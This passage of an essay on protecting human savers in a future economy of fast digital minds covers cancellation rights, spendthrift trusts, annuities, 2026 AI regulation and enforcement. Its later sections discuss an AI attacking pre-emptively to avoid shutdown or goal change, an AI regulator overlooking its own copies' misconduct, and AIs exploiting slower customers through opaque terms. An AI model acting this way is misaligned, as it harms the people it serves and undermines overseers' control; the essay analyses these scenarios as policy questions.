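No auction protects a saver who freely decides to hand over her money, but the law can give her time to change her mind. In the EU, people who buy a financial product online or by phone generally have 14 days to cancel, or 30 days for a personal pension.

This right doesn't cover shares or anything else whose price moves with the market. If it did, a buyer could keep shares that had risen and return those that had fallen, and sellers would charge for that option. The problem would be worse if retirees could cancel sales of their shares in an economy that doubled every month. Share prices might rise by nearly 40 per cent in 14 days, so retirees would nearly always cancel, and nobody would offer them a fair price.

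A delay before money leaves the account avoids this problem. American brokers may hold a withdrawal by a customer aged 65 or over if they suspect someone is exploiting her, in some cases for up to 55 business days. But delays also hold up people who have good reasons to act. Taiwan's exchange recently shortened its trading pauses because investors complained that they couldn't adjust their holdings while prices were falling, according to TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Stock Exchange Eases Trading Rules To Boost Liquidity*.

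### Trusts that the owner can't break

In a spendthrift trust, somebody gives property to a trustee, who manages it and pays the income to a beneficiary. The beneficiary can't sell or pledge future payments, and most creditors can't claim the money until the trustee pays it out. Suppose a trust holds $1 million for a woman and pays her $40,000 a year. A swindler who wins her complete confidence can take the $40,000 she receives in the first year, but not the $1 million in the trust.

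Without such a rule, some people sell future income for far less than it is worth. In 2015 the Washington Post described a young woman in Baltimore, a victim of lead poisoning, who sold future payments worth about $338,000 at the time for less than $63,000, even though such sales needed a judge's approval. Since 1974, most American workplace pensions have forbidden members to sign away their benefits, so millions of people already have a similar protection.

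A saver may not be able to set up such a trust for herself. In most American states, creditors can reach money a person puts in trust for her own benefit, so somebody who talked her into signing for a large debt could still collect. English law doesn't recognise spendthrift trusts, but it allows a protective trust, in which a beneficiary who tries to sell her right to the income loses it. The trustees then decide how much to pay her or her family.

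She gives up a lot of freedom for this safety. She can't use the capital for an operation, a business or a better investment, and she may find it hard to dismiss a bad trustee. The trust also replaces the risk of her own bad judgement with the risk of a dishonest trustee, who could take far more than the swindler. If the trustee were a digital mind, she might never notice the theft.

An investor doesn't have to trust a trustee as much if it has few decisions to make. The trust document could order it to hold particular index funds with an independent custodian and pay out 4 per cent a year. But if those funds stopped following most of the economy, the trustee would have to keep them anyway, unless a court or someone else could change the instructions. The investor would then depend on the honesty of whoever had that power.

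### Annuities

An annuity is a contract in which an insurer takes a lump sum and pays an income for life. If a woman of 65 pays $100,000 for $7,000 a year, she no longer has the $100,000, so nobody can talk her out of it. She also cannot get it back to pay for an emergency or leave it to her children.

Most annuities pay a fixed sum, or one that rises with prices. Like old bonds, these could protect her absolute wealth but not her share of wealth in a fast-growing economy. Others follow the share market, so their payments would grow with listed companies. Either kind depends on the insurer staying solvent for decades, which would be tens of thousands of subjective years if ems ran it. American states guarantee part of the income if an insurer fails, typically up to a value of $250,000.

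### How regulators treat AI at the end of 2026

In July 2023 the US SEC proposed new requirements for brokers and advisers that use AI or similar technology in dealing with investors, but it later withdrew them. *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), a summary by the law firm Vedder Price, explains that the rule aimed to stop firms from using the technology to influence investors' behaviour in ways that benefited the firm and harmed the investor. The rule would have covered more than formal advice. For example, it would have applied to an app whose design encouraged people to trade too often.

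The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with 13 others. It would have to issue a new proposal if it decided to act, according to the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025).

American firms therefore work under their existing duties. Misra (2026), in *5 acute AI compliance risks advisors face*, reports that regulators are stressing the duties of loyalty and disclosure. The SEC's head of investment management has told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). The SEC has also created a post for AI and examinations, which Nicodemus (2026), in *By creating a new AI and exams position*, sees as a sign that the SEC may enforce its rules on advisers' marketing more strictly.

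Retail brokers have begun to offer AI agents that trade. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that House Democrats asked the SEC's chairman how the agency views these agents and raised the question of AI developers' accountability.

The EU has more rules that mention software. Since 2018, firms that trade by algorithm have had to test their programs, limit their orders and be able to cancel them all at once. In 2024 the EU's securities regulator confirmed that firms using AI to serve ordinary investors still have to act in their clients' best interest. The AI Act puts strict requirements on AI that judges creditworthiness or prices life insurance, but its list of high-risk uses leaves out trading and investment advice. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI that manipulates or deceives people in ways likely to cause them significant harm, including financial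 harm. The ban could cover some of the persuasion described earlier, though a regulator would have to prove the manipulation and the harm.

Britain relies on general rules such as the Consumer Duty and on rules that hold named senior managers accountable for what their firms do. Its financial regulator said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee warned that this wait-and-see approach exposed consumers to serious harm.

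In all three places, the law makes a human-run firm responsible for what the software does. None has settled who would be responsible for a digital mind that owned itself.

### Who would catch the cheats?

A human regulator is as slow as the investors it protects. SEBI's case against Jane Street is still undecided, and an em running at 1,000 times human speed would have experienced more than 2,000 years since most of the trades.

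Late punishment would hardly deter anyone in an economy that doubled every month. Suppose a trader made $1 million unlawfully and reinvested it at that rate. A year later, the trader would have about $4 billion, and a fine of twice the original gain would take only 0.05 per cent of it. To deter cheating, fines would have to grow at least as fast as the economy.

A digital regulator could keep up, but savers would have to trust it too. If the regulator rented its AI from a company whose models also traded, the AI might overlook what its copies did. If the regulator built its own AI, its developers would need to be honest and as skilled as the best private developers.

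Some rules require much less trust in whoever enforces them. If an exchange published every order after each batch auction, anyone could recalculate the price and check whether the exchange had cheated. Programs could also check fee caps, withdrawal limits and custodians' records. But deciding whether a trade was manipulative or whether advice was in a client's interest requires judgement. As a compromise, a digital regulator could freeze suspicious transactions at once, while only human courts could confiscate property. A mistaken freeze would cause a delay instead of a permanent loss, although the judges would still have to understand the evidence.

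### Would fast minds want honest markets?

Fast minds might demand good enforcement for their own sake, because they too would need enforceable contracts and accurate records. This hope extends Hanson's argument about property from the first section. If courts let traders defraud humans, other digital minds would have to wonder whether those courts would protect them.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that present law could lead to violence between humans and AIs. An AI is property, so its owner can shut it down or change its goals. An AI that wants to keep its goals then has a reason to attack first, and humans have a reason to attack before it does. Both would be better off at peace, but neither can trust the other's promise to keep it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs at least as capable as humans the rights to make contracts, own property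 and sue those who harm them.

A contract not to attack would be useless, because nobody would be left to enforce it after an attack. Ordinary contracts could keep the peace indirectly. For example, humans might trade an AI computing time for a cure for a disease. Suppose an AI would gain 1,000 by attacking, but can gain 10 a day from trade. If it expects trade to last more than 100 days, it gains more by keeping the peace.

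In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Salib explained why courts matter. A buyer who takes goods and refuses to pay might gain 5. If the seller can sue, the buyer ends up with only 2, less than an honest deal would have brought. Most people then keep their word and never go to court. Filan suggested that a trader's reputation might be enough. Salib agreed that reputation helps a lot, but thought large dealings between strangers also need law.

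Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that AIs would become obsolete as better ones arrived. Like the retired ems Hanson describes, they would therefore want the weak to be safe.

These arguments support the assumption that nobody seizes human savings, but they give less reason to expect fair dealing. Salib told Filan that the basic model doesn't apply to an AI so powerful that it has nothing to fear from humans. The prospect of future trade also deters only acts that would end the trade. An AI could earn 11 a day instead of 10 by using terms that its customer doesn't understand, and she would keep trading with it. The right to enforce contracts would even help the AI, because it could sue her under those terms.

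Rules that are fair between people who think at the same speed can be harsh on anyone slower. If the law gave every buyer an hour to read a contract before signing, an em would have weeks of subjective time to read it, while a human with no digital help would have only the hour.

The law already adjusts to who is trading. EU rules give large financial firms far less protection when they deal with each other than they give ordinary investors, because the firms can look after themselves. Children get extra protection. In many countries they can cancel most contracts with adults, though shops and banks therefore refuse to sell them anything expensive. Adults can trade honestly with one another without that rule, just as digital minds could without a similar rule protecting humans.

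Even among professionals, self-interest hasn't reliably led to the fairest market design. The exchange in Taiwan gained revenue from a change that, according to evidence from Indriawan and colleagues, made it more expensive for investors to trade shares in large companies.

Fast minds would have more reason to protect slow investors if some of their own kind were slow. In *The Age of Em*, retired ems often run at much lower speeds because that is cheaper. They would have savings and face some of the same dangers as humans. But a retired em could pay to run faster for an hour to study an important contract, which a biological human can't do.
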